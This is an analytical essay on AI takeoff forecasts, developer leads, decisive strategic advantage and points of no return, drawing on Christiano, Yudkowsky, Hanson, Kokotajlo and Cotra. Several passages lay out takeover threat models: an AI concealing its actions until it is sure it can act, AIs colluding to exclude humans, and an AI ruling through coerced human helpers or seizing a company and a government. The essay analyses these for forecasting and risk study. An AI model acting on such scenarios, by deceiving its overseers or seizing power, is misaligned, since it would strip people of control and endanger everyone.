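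The label is also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about two thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. Under these assumptions, the boundary between slow and fast is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. If AI's output grew at that rate until it made up a third of the economy, the takeoff would be fast. But revenue is not output, and growth tends to slow as an industry gets bigger. By November 2026, Patel was asking Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing.

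In a reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently written by him, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. His view changed less than this suggests, because almost all of that probability was now on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow, and his probability of a sudden leap had continued to fall, to below 10%. He also expected takeoff to be slower if people and AI are complements, each making the other more productive, because AI would then add to output earlier than the simple model implies. Another commenter thought this effect would be small enough to ignore. Christiano added that the same future might count as fast or slow depending on how accountants value AI research compared with other mental work.

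Other forecasters' probabilities depend on the definition too. In one discussion, Christiano gave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and Kokotajlo gave 70%. A participant who had been using the everyday meaning said their figure would be more like 85% under Christiano's definition.

### Would a slower takeoff change the world sooner?

Christiano wrote his definition partly to explain how he differed from people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, who expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. He thought they agreed about what superintelligence could do but disagreed about what would happen before it arrived. He expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then, so a slow takeoff seemed to mean that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner.

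In September 2021 Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. People who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. They expected these effects "earlier" only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, and that date depends on what a person believes about how AI improves.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were holding different dates fixed, as some invented numbers show.

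| What the comparison holds fixed | Takeoff | First large effect on the economy | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Slower | 2032 | 2040 |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Faster | 2039 | 2040 |
| The present is 2021, and each forecaster has their own dates | Slower | 2032 | 2045 |
| The present is 2021, and each forecaster has their own dates | Faster | 2029 | 2030 |

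If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the slower takeoff changes the world seven years sooner, because the longer of two periods that end together must start first. If the two forecasters instead count from 2021, the slower takeoff changes the world three years later. Christiano's claim could still hold in this second comparison, for instance if the forecaster who expects a slower takeoff expected the first large effects in 2027. But that depends on when takeoff begins, and calling it "slow" doesn't specify that.

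Christiano's claim was true for the comparison he had in mind, but Yudkowsky was right that readers in 2021 could easily take it as a claim about dates. Christiano also expected a smoother and later takeoff, which made it easier to confuse smoothness with timing. Stating the comparison explicitly settles this part of the dispute, which was about wording.

They also disagreed about how much slightly weaker AI could do. Christiano argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year would therefore probably come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, and more likely years before than months. He thought this pattern had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

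Yudkowsky accepted that earlier and weaker systems would exist but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. A small gain in ability could abruptly change an AI's behaviour, because an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait, while one that was sure it could hide everything would be free to act. Weaker AI would also run into obstacles that have little to do with intelligence. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if bureaucracy causes nearly all the delay.

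Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year, and then everyone to die within seconds. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, but Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect a 3,000% stage. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

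They also drew different lessons from the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though a weak one. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, and traits that are not under selection can change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make useful systems, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

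Yudkowsky emphasizes that a fairly small change to an ape's brain was enough to produce one that could handle nuclear physics, though it had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. He infers that some small design changes must bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI developers might stumble on one. He complained that Christiano had assumed a smooth relationship between technology and impact instead of deriving it.

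Christiano gives a reason why the jump in evolution might not recur, but he does not show that AI will have no such jumps. Yudkowsky's forecast about output rests partly on slow adoption. If regulation and habit keep AI out of most of the economy, output could stay on trend through ten years of smooth progress in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky could then be right about output even if Christiano were right about how AI improves. Kokotajlo also rejects output as a measure of takeoff, for reasons that concern the point of no return.

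The disagreement matters for how people could prepare. Astral Codex Ten explains that in a slow takeoff people would see a terrifying transformation under way before the danger became extreme, so they could test AI just below human level and persuade governments to help. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would respond well even with such a warning, citing their handling of Covid. The warning could also be short. The five-year path above is smooth, yet it leaves very little time between a clear signal and the most rapid growth.

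### What has happened since 2018

Some people now think takeoff has begun. In an online exchange about whether recent years had settled the old debate, one commenter said that AI is better than most people in some areas and already makes programmers and mathematicians more productive. The earlier debate had treated takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but AI's abilities have turned out too uneven to identify a clear moment when AI becomes AGI. Another commenter replied that AI had not yet discernibly affected world output, let alone doubled it, so there had been little chance to observe Christiano's kind of takeoff. If takeoff had begun when AI had changed the world so little, this commenter argued, Christiano would call it fast.

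AI revenue rules out one extreme version of the fast view. In an earlier discussion of how much money general AI would make before takeoff, one participant guessed that the fast view allowed for anything from $10 million, perhaps earned by ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion. By late 2025, AI was making $20 billion a year, well above the low end. That figure is still compatible with most of the range, so it does not decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

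In November 2026, Christiano told Patel that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This forecast fits badly with his 2018 picture. For world output to complete a four-year doubling by late 2027, it would have to have grown by an average of about 19% a year since 2023, and it has not. If superintelligence arrives that soon, it will come without the economic boom that Christiano once expected to come first. The takeoff might still count as slow under his formal definition, because the definition does not mention superintelligence. Output could double over four years *after* superintelligence arrives and only later double in one year.

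Mowshowitz quotes a recent remark by Christiano that there is "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". In context, Christiano is describing how many things would go wrong if superintelligence arrived within a year and why people would probably need to slow down. The remark is about disruption and doesn't imply that he has given up on continuous progress. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

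### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, asked people to stop using the term "slow takeoff". He had long assumed it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, but many people were using it to mean a smooth one. A smooth takeoff might well be quicker than a sharp one, because AI would start helping with AI research earlier. In a sharp takeoff, nobody would seriously apply AI to that research until near the end. Arnold suggested using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. He worried that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and think they had more time.

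The terms are easy to confuse, as Arnold's post shows. He remarked that people now more often call the calendar-time distinction "short timelines" and "long timelines", although those terms usually describe the wait before human-level AI. One reader asked whether by "slow" and "fast" he meant how far away takeoff is.

Several commenters agreed with his complaint but not with his replacement terms. One cared most about the time between the first AI that can transform the world and AI that is far better than humans in general, and neither "smooth" nor "sharp" describes that gap. If developers could reach superintelligence just by training ever larger models, and it took about three times as much computation as the first transformative AI, progress could be perfectly smooth and the gap could still be only a year. If this computation were very expensive, both events could also be decades away,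 so a smooth and short takeoff can follow a long wait.

Another commenter disliked "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" because they suggest change slow enough for ordinary people to follow. Progress that looks incremental to an AI company could look abrupt to everyone else. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would describe duration directly, but some people found them too similar to "long timelines" and "short timelines".

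In the most useful reply, a commenter questions the need for a pair of labels, since a slow takeoff means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter prefers to choose a start and an end and estimate the time between them. One period they consider important runs from when senior government officials realize what is coming until AI systems could together take over if they wanted to. The commenter admits that both ends are vague, and they depend on who is in office as well as on AI. But the period is useful to estimate because it is when governments might take drastic action that could still matter.

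Arnold was right that "slow" misleads people. His alternatives describe smoothness well, but anyone who uses them still has to say how long takeoff will last.

### How automated research could shorten takeoff

A takeoff of months rather than decades usually requires an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up. Some feedback is normal because, as the researcher Eric Drexler points out, technology already helps people develop better technology. He also notes that self-improvement is a matter of degree, from the whole world improving a system to one system improving only itself. An intelligence explosion needs a loop strong enough to overcome whatever holds research back.

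The AI Futures Project's model of this process begins with coding. AI takes over more and more of the programming at an AI company, until an Automated Coder can do all of it. Researchers can then build their experiments much faster, but they still need computing power to run them. If building experiments takes 40% of a project's time and running them takes 60%, then even instant building would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

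To go much faster, the company has to learn more from each experiment. This depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI with better taste can speed up research even when every computer is busy. AI moves quickly from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher if its taste is already good when it masters coding, faster coding speeds up research a lot, and its taste keeps improving quickly.

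AI can then do all the research without human help. Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste, and so on. But ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort than the last.

The balance between these forces determines whether progress accelerates. The project tracks how much AI speeds up research and compares the time each doubling of that speed-up takes with the time the previous doubling took. The ratio of the two times is *b*. Each doubling is quicker than the last if *b* is below 1 and slower if *b* is above 1. When the first doubling takes *d* months, *n* doublings take *d*(1 − *b*ⁿ)/(1 − *b*) months.

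The median settings of the model behind *AI 2027* gave a *b* of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median case is about 1.2 if only research taste improves. These two values lead to very different results after a few doublings. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

| Number of doublings | Time if *b* is 0.7 | Time if *b* is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a 32-fold increase) | 11 months | 2.5 years |
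| 10 (a 1,024-fold increase) | 13 months | 8.7 years |

If *b* is 0.7, any number of doublings would fit into about 13 months, until AI reached the limits of intelligence. Research taste alone cannot keep progress accelerating if *b* is 1.2.

The project's estimate of *b* is very uncertain. In 38% of its simulations, successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than *b* alone implies, because the company keeps getting more computers and coding still helps a little. In some simulations, superintelligence follows a Superhuman AI Researcher within months, while in others the explosion dies out and further progress depends on getting more computing power.

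Lifland thinks a fast takeoff is somewhat more likely than the model suggests. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips and automate the rest of the economy. Chips and the wider economy take longer to improve than software, but even a year might be enough to make a difference. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company with a vast supply of AI researchers but too little computing power could choose problems that need more thought and fewer experiments.

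The value of *b* depends on estimates that are hard to check, such as how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a typical one. The project used the speed at which AI has moved through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast its taste improves, but taste may not follow the same pattern. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and at the end of 2025 he thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular number.

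Tom Davidson and Houlden, researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, focus instead on how much more efficiently AI achieves the same performance over time. They use that trend to judge whether AI could keep accelerating its own software progress without more computers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better guide because it expects taste to drive most of the acceleration. Its model also includes growth in a company's computing power.

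These models are mainly about software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a Forethought report, discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings from progress in AI itself. Cotra similarly prefers to judge takeoff by what AI achieves in the physical world. A takeoff could be over in software but far from over in factories.

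### How long do forecasters expect takeoff to last?

Published forecasts of takeoff duration use different starts and ends. The table includes the one from Scott Alexander described earlier.

| Forecast | Start | End | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value | AI can do all of them | About three years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all human jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Within a year |
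| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | TED-AI | One year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under one year, 60% chance of under three |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Median of four years |

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on when you start counting. In Davidson's forecast, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, takeoff lasts up to four years if you count from the point when AI can do 20% of jobs, but a year or less if you count from the point when it can do 100%.

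Lifland's one-year figure comes from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where he added a year to his median for the superhuman coder to get his median for TED-AI. His December 2025 forecast implies a median between one and three years, but its end point is higher, so the increase is not evidence that he had come to expect slower progress. Without his adjustments, the model gave a 26% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 43% chance of one under three, so its median was longer than three years.

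The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are stated as dates, but they also contain information about takeoff. They are that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose one forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance and TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and expects SAR to come first. That forecaster thinks that if SAR arrives by then, there is an even chance that TED-AI will too, so the gap would be less than a year in at least half of those cases.

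They also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if a software-only singularity happens. That year includes both the time to SAR and the takeoff after it, so adding it to the date of SAR would count the time to SAR twice.

Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence, because people can use it to build better AI. This is likely if the feedback loop is strong. But the simulations that fizzle out also contain an SAR, so its arrival does not guarantee a short takeoff.

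Takeoff duration may also depend on when takeoff starts. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, partly because both are more likely if automation speeds up research a lot. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the *AI 2027* value, about twice the share in all simulations. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. He suspects that if human-level AI comes late, takeoff could be *extremely* fast, because companies will have built up so much computing power for it to use. If so, a forecaster who moves their forecast for human-level AI from 2030 to 2045 should also expect a shorter takeoff.

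## How long a lead would give one developer decisive power?

Whether the leading developer gains decisive power depends largely on its *lead*, the time its closest rival needs to get to where the leader is now. The length of takeoff does not determine the outcome. A one-year takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence could end with one company able to impose its will on everyone else, or with five companies reaching superintelligence in the same month.

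Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of takeoff with the leads that past projects had over their rivals. In six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, the second country followed the first by between about one month (putting a person into space) and about 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). The gap for the atomic bomb was 49 months. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish it before a second one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

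A six-month lead could be decisive even if the rival's takeoff has already begun. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which AI needs nine months to reach the "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. If two projects follow this schedule six months apart, the first finishes while the second is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable its competitors for good.

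If a takeoff lasts a year but the lead is only a week, the leader may achieve nothing decisive before its rival catches up. The time to decisive advantage is therefore separate from takeoff duration. It could be shorter, if AI well below superintelligence is enough to dominate everyone, or longer, if the leader must first build weapons. A decisive advantage might also never come. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that AI might become far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people could control different copies of it. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

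### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these questions on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself, and many people have since taken the debate to be about speed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson because he thought any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". But a decentralized change can also be fast, and Hanson expected it to be very fast.

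Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition, sometime in the next century, to global growth 100 or 1,000 times faster than today's. He put the current doubling time of the world economy at 15 years. Output would double about every two months if growth were 100 times faster, and in less than a week if it were 1,000 times faster. Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument would still hold if the intelligence explosion took two years rather than days.

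Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed somewhat about speed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be predicting that one AI would double its capability some sixty times in about a week, which he found far beyond anything that growth economics or AI research suggested. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, except perhaps for the last stage, and that it might take some years to get an AI to the critical point. But Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether a single project could grow so much faster than everyone else.

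Hanson's doubts came from his view of how AI improves. If it improves mostly by accumulating thousands of useful pieces of software and knowledge, developers will buy, sell and copy these pieces, and the whole industry will advance together. One project could get far ahead only if a few deep insights into the design of minds mattered much more than everything else. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would improve it only about a millionfold, which he thought was far too little. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable design do vastly better than another.

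His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but then lost most of its funding and dispersed without displacing anyone. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped too little with the work of improving them. That is a fair reply, because a better AI researcher may well be able to design its own successor, which a better mouse cannot do. Engelbart's failure shows that good tools are not enough to start an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about tools that can do the research themselves.

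In a live debate in 2011, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The motion didn't mention dates. Hanson argued that early humans displaced their rivals almost completely because they could share so little with them. Farming, he said, spread about half by conquest and half by imitation. He placed the start of the Industrial Revolution in Edinburgh, which gained an advantage but didn't take over the world. He expected copying to keep getting easier.

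In 2014, Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He again accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up economic growth, but asked how a small project could become better at innovating than the rest of the world combined. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it alone, when in fact it took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

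Paul Christiano made a similar objection in a contribution to Grace's discussion. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. It would then match a team spending $10 trillion, which was still only a modest part of world output. A larger project would need a smaller increase. A company that already spends $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same level.

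Hanson's argument also has a gap, which Yudkowsky pointed out at the time. Even if no AI project gets far ahead of the others, all the AIs together may get far ahead of humanity, and they might then agree to exclude people. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Measuring one developer's lead cannot settle this dispute about whether AIs would respect human property.

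### A slow takeoff with a single winner

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive advantage without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Each project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if it makes a small fraction of all discoveries.

He assumed a slow takeoff of the kind Christiano expected, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a thirty-year lead during the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world. One warship of a new type could sometimes defeat an entire fleet of the previous type, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be just as decisive. Technology projects often have leads of that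 length, so he put the chance that one project or AI would be *able* to take over, even in a slow takeoff, at 30% or more.

His argument depends on a simple relation:

lead in old-pace years = calendar lead in years × speed-up

An old-pace year is the amount of progress people used to make in a year. If everyone now works at ten times the old pace, a rival six months behind has five old-pace years of progress to make up. The middle column below converts a six-month lead into old-pace years at different speeds.

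| Speed-up | Value of a six-month calendar lead | Calendar lead if the leader stays only half an old-pace year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 old-pace year | 3 months |
| 10 times | 5 old-pace years | 18 days |
| 200 times | 100 old-pace years | 22 hours |

If progress runs at twice the old pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026, a six-month lead equals one year at the old pace, and a one-year lead has rarely been enough for conquest. For six months to equal Kokotajlo's thirty years, progress would have to be 60 times faster for the whole period. If the speed-up rises steadily from 2 to 10 times over the six months, it averages 6, and the lead equals only three years at the old pace.

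The right-hand column shows a mistake that Kokotajlo later found in his own argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. A company that is six months ahead today has secrets that would take a rival six months to match at today's pace. If published research then makes everyone ten times faster, a rival can match those secrets in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the company would need ten times as many secrets. It is therefore wrong to multiply today's lead by a future speed-up.

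Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap becomes much smaller. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a takeoff spread across many projects makes decisive advantage less likely. He still believed that a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough for decisive advantage if a project could keep it, and that such leads were common when he wrote.

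The same mistake would make Hanson's scenario look much more dangerous than he thought it was. In 2008 he supposed that the first project to run a working copy of a human brain on a computer could hardly be more than a year ahead of the next. He was describing the gap before growth speeds up, and he expected sales and leaks to spread the technology afterwards. Multiplying that year by 100 to account for growth 100 times faster would wrongly turn it into a lead of a century.

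The size of the speed-up therefore matters less than how much of it the leader can keep for itself. If a company's own AI does most of its research, and outsiders cannot use that AI, its rivals get little of the benefit. Its calendar lead could then hold steady or grow, as in Bostrom's example. Kokotajlo suggests that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company decisive power. Christiano had objected that a company hoarding its technology would fall behind companies that sold theirs, because it needs chips and other goods from the rest of the economy, though he thought a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

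### Leaks, theft and factories

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs and expertise. Stolen knowledge does not always end a lead quickly, however. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years after the first American bomb to build its own.

Stealing a finished AI could save much more time than stealing a bomb design. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, needs only suitable computers to run it. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak, and that a powerful system held back for safety reasons might well leak or be stolen. The developer's calendar lead would then drop to almost nothing, too little to give it much advantage however fast progress became. The developer would still keep some advantage if the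 thief had fewer computers.

AI might also make secrets easier to keep. Bostrom notes that human organisations leak partly because employees have their own aims, which the parts of an AI system need not have. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, imagined a government copying the brains of a few carefully chosen, loyal experts and running the copies as a workforce with a single purpose. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also expected most projects to seek profit and to choose people for skill instead of loyalty. For AI systems that companies train from scratch, secrecy would depend on whether all the copies share the same aims.

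Followers may find it harder to imitate the leader as the gap grows. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who is sheltered by the riders ahead but loses that shelter after falling too far behind. A company still using last year's methods might not be able to use this year's discovery. If progress were 200 times faster, a company could fall that far behind in about two days.

Turning knowledge into power takes time too, and this may limit what a developer can do with a lead more than leaks do. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials each route to power requires and how long someone would have to control the AI to complete it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours of access could therefore attempt only some of these routes.

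A forecaster should apply the lead calculation separately to each kind of work. If research runs at 200 times the old pace while construction runs at its usual speed, a developer with a six-month lead has designs a century ahead of its rival's but has had only six extra months to build anything. If each new weapon takes two years to manufacture, rivals have that long to notice the factory, steal the plans or attack. The developer gets the full benefit of the century's lead only if it can act through software or its AI can also speed up construction. Kokotajlo's comparison with warships leaves out this difference, because a country thirty years ahead in 1900 would have been thirty years ahead in shipyards as well as designs.

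A large lead over rivals also doesn't necessarily put a developer beyond its own government's control. Bostrom expects that governments that foresee superintelligence would nationalise promising projects on their territory, and that powerful states would steal or destroy projects elsewhere. Christiano likewise thought in 2014 that an economically dominant AI company would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the world's resources. A company with a secret lead of several months may be safest from government intervention while officials don't believe the technology is close.

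### Having the power and using it

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years and did not conquer the world. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader suggested that the country could have conquered the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a huge area, much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. We can't tell from the peaceful outcome whether the United States declined to use a decisive advantage or never had one.

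Kokotajlo makes the same distinction for AI. A project able to take over might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it might try and fail. The project's leaders may also not be the ones who decide whether to try, because if they cannot control their AI, the AI holds the advantage their lead created. When Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over a government, he usually assumes that the company's AIs have already taken over the company.

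In November 2026 Christiano estimated the chance of superintelligence separately from the risk of AI takeover. He told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of AI taking over during that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would significantly slow them.

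The one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown, while the 10% figure appears to allow for one, so dividing 10% by one third does not reliably give a 30% chance that a superintelligence would take over. The full-speed estimates are easier to compare because they have nearly the same condition. If only a superintelligence could take over, they imply that more than 30% of the cases where one arrived would end in a takeover within the year. If weaker AI could also take over, the figure could be lower. The one-year limit also leaves out part of the risk, because a superintelligence that arrives in the eleventh month and takes over in the fourteenth would count towards the one in three but not towards the takeover estimate.

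Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Mowshowitz gives no deadline for that outcome, so the risk for the coming year could be much lower than 50%.

Christiano also told Patel that it was urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. He thought each possibility plausible enough to investigate, but did not say which was most likely. Overthrowing one government requires less power than decisive strategic advantage, since an AI that had seized the US government might still face a nuclear-armed China. It might be close to a decisive advantage, though, if the country it controlled also had most of the world's advanced AI.

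### Could AI take over while it still needs people?

An AI that killed everyone who maintains its power stations would soon stop working. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might stop depending on people. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems, together with the mines, factories, chip plants and robots they run, that could keep growing their own population if every human died. She thinks it is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it existing within twenty years and a 10–20% chance that it never will. His median estimate is fifty years.

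Lee bases his forecast on how slowly robots have spread. He visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't. He thinks humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and break down too often. Once someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to make the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots needed. He adds that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants from textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads.

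Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so smarter AI could make existing designs much more useful. She expects companies to train AI on the tasks that limit chip production, because demand for chips makes this profitable, and she expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar work by trial and error. Superintelligent AI might also do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks that developing it could take decades.

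Cotra says that an AI seems to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct. This applies only to an AI that wants to survive. Taking over doesn't require self-sufficiency, because rulers can depend on the people they rule. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with small forces of their own, helped by disease and many local allies, and did not need to replace the population. In the discussion under Grace's post, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could do something similar by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge afterward.

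Cotra therefore wants to track how many people AI needs, as well as when that number will reach zero. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If the number falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. She thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks this estimate is far too low, because mines, forests and telephone lines all over the world need someone on site for the last 1% of the work. He agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of obedient humans a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would refuse.

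People disagree about whether takeover requires self-sufficiency partly because they mean different things by "takeover". Those who picture an AI getting rid of people will expect it to wait for robots and automated chip plants, which even Cotra thinks could take most of a decade. They can expect takeover much sooner if they picture an AI giving people orders, because the workers and factories already exist. The rest of the disagreement is about how many people an AI would need, whether they would obey, and how quickly a superintelligence could invent a substitute for them. A developer's six-month lead looks far too short if decisive power requires an economy that runs without people, but it could be long enough if the winner can take over the existing economy.

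## When would the outcome become impossible to reverse?

People could lose the chance to prevent a takeover years before any AI has the power to carry one out. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that planners should care about this earlier date, the point of no return, which he defined relative to the people working to reduce AI risk. He built on a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, who advised people to focus on the period in which they can still act, not on the date of the disaster itself. Ord mentioned climate change, whose effects are so delayed that the last chance to avoid them can pass long before the damage appears.

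In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI and kept it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers will soon have their own versions. There is too little time to convince them of the danger, so they will release unaligned AI, and only more unaligned AI could oppose it. People have already lost at this point, even though the conquest might take years. The date when the outcome becomes irreversible depends on how quickly rivals catch up and how long it would take to persuade them. If they are nine months behind and persuading them would take eighteen, the last chance to start persuading them came nine months before the first developer finished its AI.

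Christiano's worry about theft has the same form. He told Patel that if China stole a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano expects fixing the companies' security to take months at least, possibly six to twelve. If he is right, companies that want to be able to slow down later may have to start improving security up to a year before the explosion, before the AI that would make them want to slow down exists.

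Kokotajlo's other examples involve much weaker AI. In one, many narrow systems are used throughout the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. In the other, persuasion tools have ruined public reasoning, as described earlier. Kokotajlo adds that the community trying to reduce the risk might fall apart or get worse at working out what is true.

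Political opposition and damage to public debate seem less final than the release of superhuman AI, because an accident or an election can weaken the opposition and the debate can recover. A change of opinion would not stop an unaligned superhuman AI once several developers had released it.

### Would the economy give a warning?

Forecasters often use world output both to date the arrival of powerful AI and to measure takeoff. Cotra, for example, has defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. In a companion to his essay on takeover, Kokotajlo argued that world output is overrated for both purposes.

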